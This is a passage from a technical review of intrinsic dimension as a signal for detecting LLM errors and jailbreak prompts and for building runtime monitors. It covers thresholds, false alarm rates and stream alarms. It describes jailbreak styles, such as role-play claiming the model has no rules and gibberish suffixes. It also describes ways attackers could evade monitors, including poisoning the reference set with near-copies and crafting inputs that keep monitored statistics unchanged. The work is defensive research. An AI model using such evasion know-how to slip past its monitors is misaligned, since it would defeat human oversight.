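Results were similar for other models. The rule did slightly better than validation loss on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and slightly worse on full answers from a 1-billion-parameter Llama. It did best on summaries written by Mistral, with an average AUROC of 0.771, against 0.741 for the next-best rule and 0.712 for validation loss. The exact layer doesn't always matter much. On TriviaQA, simple classifiers trained on the chosen layer of Llama-3.1-8B and on the three layers on either side had AUROCs within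 0.01 of each other.

These classifiers face the problem that Lee and Kang found in image detectors, since each one trains and tests on the same dataset. A classifier trained on trivia answers, for example, may learn features of trivia errors that other errors don't share. Training on four datasets and testing on the fifth would show how much of the accuracy carries over to a new dataset.

### Why the re-test disagrees

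The table's first row contradicts the earlier result. On TriviaQA, Yin and colleagues reported an AUROC of about 0.77 without worked examples, while Wang and colleagues got 0.50 for both of their models. Wang and colleagues thank Yin for discussions, so they are less likely to have simply misread the method.

Dimension may have failed because it was measured at the last token. Wang and colleagues limited answers to 30 tokens, and Llama often kept writing up to the limit, repeating itself or contradicting its first statement. The last token then reflects the rambling more than the answer. Cutting the answers after the first sentence raised semantic entropy's score on Llama from 0.531 to 0.749, but dimension's only to 0.584. Mistral usually stopped after one sentence, and dimension failed there too, so rambling is at most part of the explanation.

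The rule for choosing a layer explains another part of the difference between the two studies' results. Wang and colleagues found that the rule often chose a layer where the dimension score did much worse than at its best layer. The studies also used different models, prompts and graders. Instruction tuning may matter too, because Yin and colleagues found that the average dimension tended to rise as they tuned a Llama-2 model to follow instructions. Running both graders on the original Llama-2 answers would be a sensible first step towards finding the cause. Until someone does, the score is not reliable enough to use on a new model.

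A matched comparison would show whether intrinsic dimension differs between right and wrong answers when other factors are held nearly constant. For each question, a researcher could sample many answers from one model and pair a right answer with a wrong one of the same number of tokens. The two answers share a topic, difficulty and length, and roughly a style. If the wrong answer has the higher dimension in about half of the pairs, the dimension carries no information about correctness beyond those factors.

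Wrong answers are often also unusual, so tests of an error detector need a separate control for unfamiliarity. An error detector should flag popular misconceptions even though they are familiar, whereas a novelty detector would flag correct answers about obscure people because they are unfamiliar.

Much current work on error detection does not use intrinsic dimension. In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) train classifiers on a model's activations to judge each step of its written reasoning. They report AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.93 on three models, with labels from Claude 4.5. To be useful, a dimension score would have to improve such a classifier or work where no labels exist.

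### Detecting hostile prompts

People write adversarial prompts, often called jailbreaks, to make a model ignore its safety training. *CurvaLID* (Yung, Huang and colleagues, 2025) screens for these prompts before they reach the language model. It measures dimension in a small separate network, so the same screen can protect any model.

They first train this network on harmless prompts from four datasets to name the dataset each prompt came from. The network's last hidden layer then gives one vector per prompt. The first feature is a method-of-moments estimate of the local dimension at that vector.

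The other two features describe how sharply the text turns from word to word, at each of the network's two convolutional layers. For consecutive word vectors *u* and *v* with an angle *θ* between them, the measure is

curvature = *θ* / (1/‖*u*‖ + 1/‖*v*‖)

averaged over the prompt. The name is loose. Doubling the size of a curve halves its ordinary curvature, but doubling the word vectors doubles this measure, so it also reflects their length. A final classifier, trained on both harmless and hostile prompts, combines the three features.

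The main test used 1,200 harmless prompts and 1,319 hostile ones. The hostile prompts included role-play instructions that tell the model it has no rules, requests followed by a computer-generated string of gibberish, and altered maths problems. Their average dimension was 19.5, compared with 3.5 for the harmless prompts. The table shows the main test, the separate features, and three harder conditions:

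| Condition | Hostile prompts caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| All three features | 100% | 1.6% |
| Dimension only | 93.2% | 1.3% |
| Curvature only, first layer | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Curvature only, second layer | 80.9% | 26.2% |
| Harmless test prompts from two unseen datasets | 100% | 5.9% |
| No hostile prompts in training, local outlier factor | 84.0% | 4.7% |
| No hostile prompts in training, isolation forest | 90.2% | 9.0% |

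Dimension catches most attacks, and curvature helps to catch the remaining 7%. Detection depends heavily on how the researchers measure dimension. When Yung and colleagues estimated a local dimension for each word within a prompt, the estimates for harmless and hostile prompts overlapped heavily, because the nearest neighbours were mostly punctuation and words like "the". A single dimension estimated from all of a prompt's word vectors didn't separate the groups either, and its correlation with the prompt's length was 0.92.

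### What counts as hostile

The detector's design suggests it responds to novelty. The small network learns only what distinguishes four harmless datasets, so other kinds of prompt may land far from all four clusters, which tends to raise the dimension estimate. If so, harmless prompts of a new kind should cause false alarms.

The test on unseen datasets partly confirms this. Yung and colleagues trained the system on two of the harmless datasets and tested it on the other two. They emphasize that overall accuracy fell by only one percentage point, but the false positive rate rose from 1.6% to 5.9%. The unseen prompts were fairly similar to the familiar ones, since all four datasets consist largely of questions and short instructions. Pasted code, long contracts or harmless role-play would be a harder test. The last two rows of the table show how much worse the system performs when trained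 without hostile examples, as it effectively would be for a user facing a new type of attack.

Language is an even clearer confounder. The system caught about 99% of hostile prompts in nine languages other than English, but the harmless prompts in that test came from the same four English datasets, so a filter that flagged everything not written in English would have done equally well. Testing the system on harmless prompts in the same nine languages would show whether it detects hostility or just language.

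Yung and colleagues ran some controls for length and style. Removing harmless prompts shorter than the median of 106 characters left the false positive rate at 1.9%, and adding spelling mistakes to harmless prompts left it at 1.5%, so the detector probably doesn't just flag long or misspelt text. But removing the shortest harmless prompts doesn't match the harmless and hostile prompts in length, and a spelling mistake is much less unusual than a string of gibberish.

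A better control would separate the form of an attack from its purpose. Researchers could use the same role-play template to request a cake recipe, and make the same harmful request in plain English. If the detector flags the recipe request and passes the harmful one, it is detecting the style of known attacks. It could still catch jailbreaks copied from the internet, but it would miss a new one written in ordinary prose.

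## Building a runtime monitor and judging it

Researchers mostly judged the detectors in the last two sections by AUROC, on test sets with many anomalies. A runtime monitor, which runs beside a deployed model and raises alarms, works under harder conditions. Only one input in ten thousand may be anomalous, the developer usually has to set the alarm threshold before seeing any anomalies, and each false alarm interrupts a user or takes up a reviewer's time.

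### Stating the event

Designing a monitor starts with writing down which event should raise an alarm, because an unfamiliar input and a wrong answer are different events. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured how far they differ by simulating a perfect novelty detector, which flags every out-of-distribution image and nothing else. They tested it with two networks and 27 sets of images that were corrupted, adversarial or from new classes, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it caught. Even with new classes, which the classifier always gets wrong, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most of those tests, because the classifier also made mistakes on ordinary images. With corrupted and adversarial images, it missed more errors and also rejected many images that the classifier got right.

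The gap is far larger when unfamiliar images are rare. A classifier with 92% accuracy makes about 80,000 errors on a million ordinary images. If 100 more images come from new classes, a perfect novelty detector catches those 100 errors and misses the other 80,000.

Guérin and colleagues recommend that a monitor detect the model's errors, which they call out-of-model-scope detection, rather than unfamiliar inputs. Labelled data shows whether an answer is wrong, but nobody can say how bright a photograph must be before it stops being in-distribution. They also compared six monitors and found that the ranking by errors caught differed from the ranking by unfamiliar images caught. Neither definition fits hostile prompts, which can look familiar and get accurate answers, so a monitor for them needs a definition of which requests count as hostile.

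### Fixing the reference set, the layer and *k*

The developer then stores the representations of a large sample of ordinary inputs as a fixed reference set. If the system kept adding recent inputs, a slow drift would become part of the reference set and stop looking unusual. An attacker could also send a few near-copies of a hostile prompt in advance, which would lower the dimension estimate for the hostile prompt itself.

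If the monitor is meant to detect the model's errors, its reference set should leave out examples that the model gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues tested this with a monitor that draws a box around the training representations of each class. Leaving out the misclassified examples raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, and precision stayed at 68%. The benefit may be smaller for a dimension estimate, because one stray point can greatly enlarge a box but is only one of perhaps 100 neighbours used in the estimate.

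The layer, the token position, any rescaling of the vectors, the estimator and *k* all have to stay fixed too. A developer can choose them on development data kept out of the final test. The exact value of *k* may not matter much. Udayangani and colleagues found that their street-scene detector performed about equally well when *k* and the number of stored examples per class were both above about 50.

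Any update to the model requires a new reference set and a new threshold. If an update only swapped two units in the chosen layer, along with their connections, the model would give the same answers, but the new vectors would no longer line up with the stored ones and the distances between them would be wrong. Fine-tuning changes the coordinates in less obvious ways. The developer should therefore keep the original inputs as well as their vectors, so the new model can process them again.

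### Setting the threshold

To set the threshold, the developer scores ordinary inputs that appear in neither the training data nor the reference set. A threshold at the 99th percentile of these scores gives a false positive rate of about 1%, provided that future traffic resembles those inputs. If both unusually high and unusually low dimensions raise an alarm, the false positive rates of the two thresholds must add up to that 1%.

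Showing that a monitor has a low false positive rate takes a lot of calibration data. If none of *n* independent ordinary inputs raises an alarm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that fewer than one ordinary input in 10,000 raises an alarm therefore takes about 30,000 inputs with no alarms. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of monitors for AI agents, had only 23 independent ordinary cases for calibration on one benchmark. Even if none of them had raised an alarm, the true rate could have been as high as 12%, so the study set no threshold for that benchmark.

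The same study shows that a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a monitor will catch positive cases at a low false positive rate. On another agent benchmark, one monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 positive cases at the threshold meant for a 5% false positive rate. This can happen if a small group of ordinary cases gets the highest scores. For example, if 8% of the ordinary cases score above every positive case and the rest score below, the AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that flags only 5% of ordinary cases catches no positive cases. A dimension-based monitor is especially prone to this because some ordinary inputs may lie in regions that really are high-dimensional. Thresholds can also fail to carry over to new data. On the same benchmark, thresholds meant to flag 10% of ordinary cases flagged 18.7% to 20.0% of them in the test.

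Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested whether adding examples of anomalies to the calibration data improves a monitor's threshold, using 24 image monitors and nine kinds of threat. Thresholds were best when the calibration data included the same threat as the test, but adding a mixture of other threats did not help. When the threat is unknown, they recommend using only ordinary images, labelled by whether the classifier got them right, and balancing the share of errors caught against the share of correct answers accepted. Published results that rely on thresholds tuned to a known threat are therefore likely to be better than a monitor's results against an unknown one.

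The false positive rate also has to be measured over the right unit. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) sets its thresholds for whole conversations, because one false flag can interrupt a harmless session. Its test conversations average about 19 scored passages. If each passage had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 17% of harmless conversations of that length would have at least one.

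### What an alarm does

The right response to an alarm depends on how many alarms are false. Take a service with 1,000,000 inputs a day, of which 100 are anomalous, and a monitor that catches 95% of the anomalies:

| False positive rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
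| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

At a 5% false positive rate, a team that spends one minute on each alarm needs more than 100 people working eight hours a day to find 95 anomalies. Most detectors cannot achieve the performance in the last row. If the scores of ordinary and anomalous inputs follow normal distributions with the same spread, detecting 95% of anomalies requires an AUROC of 0.99 at a 5% false positive rate and about 0.9999 at 0.01%.

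Blocking every flagged input is therefore rarely acceptable, but an alarm can trigger a slower, more accurate check. If that check catches 95% of the anomalies it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary inputs, the 50,090 alarms in the first row shrink to about 90 true and 500 false ones. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. A second score based on the same neighbour distances would probably repeat many of the first one's errors.

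*Undercurrent* (2026), a system for monitoring the activations of language models on live traffic, offers two ways to connect a monitor. An inline monitor can stop a request before the model generates the next token. An asynchronous monitor only observes, and it loses data if it falls behind instead of slowing the model. A dimension score that raises thousands of false alarms a day should start as an asynchronous monitor. *Undercurrent* also raises an error when it is misconfigured instead of silently capturing the wrong activations. Dimension estimates need this safeguard because vectors from the wrong layer would still give a plausible number.

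### Alarms on a stream

Some problems show up only over many inputs. In March 2018 a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and Sjögren and Trygg note that just before the crash its vision system classified the pedestrian as different kinds of object in different frames. Other examples are a failing camera, a new group of users or a coordinated attack. A stream monitor looks for such changes across a sequence of inputs instead of judging each input alone.

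The obvious choice is to estimate the dimension of the last 1,000 inputs with TwoNN, but this responds weakly to a small group of anomalies. If 5% of the inputs have a dimension of 40 and the rest have a dimension of 20, the pooled estimate is the harmonic mean:

1 / (0.95/20 + 0.05/40) ≈ 20.5

The standard error is about 20/√1000, or 0.6, so the change is smaller than the noise. It would take about 14,000 inputs for the change to reach three standard errors.

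Counting single-input alarms works much better than averaging, which hides the anomalies among the ordinary inputs. With 100 neighbours from the frozen reference set, a threshold of about 23.3 flags 5% of the ordinary inputs and nearly all inputs with a dimension of 40. A window of 1,000 ordinary inputs produces about 50 alarms, with a standard deviation of 7, while the mixed window produces about 97. Real traffic varies more than this example because similar requests arrive together and the mix changes with the time of day. The normal range for the count should therefore come from recorded traffic.

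A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, can count alarms without a fixed window. It starts at zero, adds 1 for each single-input alarm, subtracts a small amount for every input, and returns to zero whenever it would become negative. If it subtracts 0.07 per input, the sum tends to fall on ordinary traffic, where 5% of inputs raise alarms. On the mixed traffic it rises by about 27 per 1,000 inputs until it reaches a limit and triggers a stream alarm. *TERMon* (2026), a monitor for AI on small devices, has a similar two-stage design. It checks whether eight simple measurements of each input, its activations and the output stay within their usual ranges, then uses a sequential rule to find faults that persist.

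*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets the limits of its stream monitor using only streams in which nothing changed. It keeps the most sensitive limit whose share of false alarms on those streams is within the target. In the test, an alarm before the change counts as false, and one after it counts as a detection only if it comes within 33 turns. A deadline matters because a late alarm may be useless.

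False alarms add up when a monitor checks repeatedly. A monitor that checks 5,000 windows a day, each with a 1% false positive rate, raises about 50 false stream alarms a day. *What Changed?* (2026) limits the overall chance of a false alarm with a method based on betting. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the stream has changed, at odds that give no expected profit if it hasn't. Without a change, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%, however often the monitor checks. The paper runs two such bets for different kinds of change, so each must reach 40 units to keep the overall chance at or below 5%.

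A stream monitor based on dimension would also have to beat simpler statistics. Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, compared several on windows of 200 text embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole texts. He made some windows less varied while keeping their mean and covariance exactly the same, so that a check on those two quantities would miss the change. The table shows the share of altered windows that each statistic caught:

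| Statistic | Caught at 5% false positives | Caught at 1% false positives | Milliseconds per window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurtosis | 100% | 100% | 0.04 |
| Kernel test | 100% | 100% | 1.01 |
| Neighbour distance | 78% | 64% | 0.46 |
| Persistent homology, total persistence | 94% | 75% | 4.64 |
| Persistent homology, first landscape | 6% | 0% | 4.64 |

Kurtosis here is the average fourth power of the Mahalanobis distance. The kernel test compares the similarity of points within and between two windows. The last two rows summarize the same persistent homology calculation in different ways, so even the choice of summary can determine whether a monitor works. The first landscape caught nothing at a 1% false positive rate, which its AUROC of 0.75 does not show.

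Kaleche then optimized an attack to keep the mean, covariance, neighbour distances and kurtosis unchanged. The AUROC of neighbour distance and kurtosis fell to 0.61, but the kernel test's stayed at 1.00. The kernel test needs a well-chosen length scale, since a common default gave an AUROC of only 0.60 on the simpler attack. Kaleche also measured the embeddings' TwoNN dimension, which was 7 to 9, but used it only to decide how many linear directions to keep. An alarm based on that dimension remains untested. It might fail against the same attack because it also relies on neighbour distances.

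### Computing cost

Comparing one new vector with 50,000 stored vectors of 4,096 numbers takes about 0.4 billion operations, half of them multiplications and half additions. A language model with 8 billion parameters uses about 16 billion operations to process one token. One search therefore takes about 2.6% as much computation as one token, and scoring a 500-token answer once adds about 0.005% to the computation needed to generate it. The stored vectors take up 0.4 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. A monitor that scores every token at each of 32 layers would add about 80% to the model's own computation.

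Some alternatives need far less computation. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, needs only 4,096 multiplications per vector, 50,000 times fewer than the neighbour search. *RangeAD* (2026) checks whether activations leave their usual range while the model runs, and adds negligible time. But a monitor that already measures neighbour distance can compute the intrinsic dimension with almost no extra computation, because it only needs the logarithms of about 100 ratios.

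### Monitors in practice

Aviation has some of the most developed guidance on runtime monitors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) reports that the European aviation safety agency, EASA, distinguishes three things to monitor: a model's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation. The paper describes established monitors for inputs and outputs but none for the internal representation. A dimension score would monitor the internal representation, but the paper proposes a more specific check of whether the representation contains the features the model needs for its prediction.

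Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the planned limits. Another checks the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges. The last compares the network's internal features with those from correct detections in training. The network made errors on about 20% of the 2,212 test images. The percentages below follow from the paper's results:

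| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Position and angle | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Internal features | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

The monitors of position and image properties did barely better than rejecting images at random, which would reject equal shares of errors and correct images. The monitor of internal features did better, which is encouraging for monitors that use representations. Together, the three monitors rejected 41% of all images and still missed half of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the false alarms make the current monitors unsuitable for safety-critical systems. On deliberately corrupted images, the image-property monitor was usually much better at catching errors than the feature monitor, but it also rejected many correct images.

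Other kinds of monitor already run outside the laboratory. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, lists a flight test of a collision-avoidance network with runtime checks, and commercial monitoring software. For language models, *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) says developers increasingly use activation probes to monitor deployed systems, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) develops such probes for Google's models. These probes learn from labelled examples of the behaviour they should catch, so they don't need intrinsic dimension as an indirect sign of it.

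As of December 2026, there seems to be no published account of a deployed monitor that uses intrinsic dimension. Even recent work is experimental. For example, *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) measures how noise and adversarial changes affect local dimension in two speech models. Companies may use such monitors without publishing them, and the technical files of robots or medical devices could describe some. Guérin and colleagues name surgical robots and drones among the reasons to build monitors, but their experiments use standard image datasets.

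### An acceptance test

The developer first has to compare a dimension-based monitor with one that uses neighbour distance, computed from the same vectors, reference set and *k*. The developer can then train two simple classifiers, one on distance, vector length and the model's confidence, and the other on those inputs plus dimension. Testing both on data from sources not used in training shows how much dimension adds. SupLID did better with dimension than with neighbour distance, but the set-up favoured dimension.

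The test data should include four kinds of difficult input:

1. Unfamiliar but harmless inputs, such as questions in a new language or foggy photographs that the model still interprets correctly. In Dario and colleagues' test with medium fog, the network was right on 74% of the images, and the image-property monitor rejected 79% of those.

2. Familiar but dangerous inputs, such as a harmful request in ordinary prose or a typical photograph that the classifier gets wrong. A novelty detector will miss many of these, and the developer needs to know how many.

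3. Gradual drift. The developer can mix a new kind of input into recorded traffic, raise its share slowly from zero to 5%, and count how many inputs pass before the alarm. Running the monitor on the original recording shows how often it raises false alarms.

4. Inputs from an attacker who knows the layer, the reference set and the threshold. The detector of Ma and colleagues withstood its developers' own attack but failed in the tests of *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018).

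The attacks used to train a detector also affect its false positive rate. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) found that a dimension-based detector trained on certain attacks had a high false positive rate on every dataset except MNIST.

An evaluation's main result should be the false positive rate at a fixed detection rate, such as 95%, with the threshold set before the test. AUROC can accompany this result but not replace it. The evaluation should also convert the false positive rate into false alarms per day and report the uncertainty, which is large when there are few positive cases. For example, a monitor that catches 36 of 38 anomalies has a measured detection rate of 95%, but its true rate could be from about 82% to 99%.

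### Roles for a dimension score

The available evidence best supports using dimension as an auxiliary feature, alongside neighbour distance and the model's confidence. It takes almost no extra computation once the neighbour search is done, and it has improved some image detectors. A developer should still drop it if it doesn't reduce false positives in the acceptance test.

An offline audit is also reasonable. A team could estimate dimension on a day's recorded inputs, group the inputs by topic and length, and have people examine the most unusual cases in each group. False alarms would take up some review time but wouldn't interrupt users. An audit can also compare a model's average dimension with that of its earlier versions, if the inputs stay the same.

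The evidence does not support using dimension as the sole alarm. On street scenes, dimension alone did worse than the classifier's energy, and in the re-test on language models it identified wrong answers little better than chance. In *CurvaLID*, it separated hostile prompts from harmless ones well, but that result has not been tested on harmless prompts of very different kinds.
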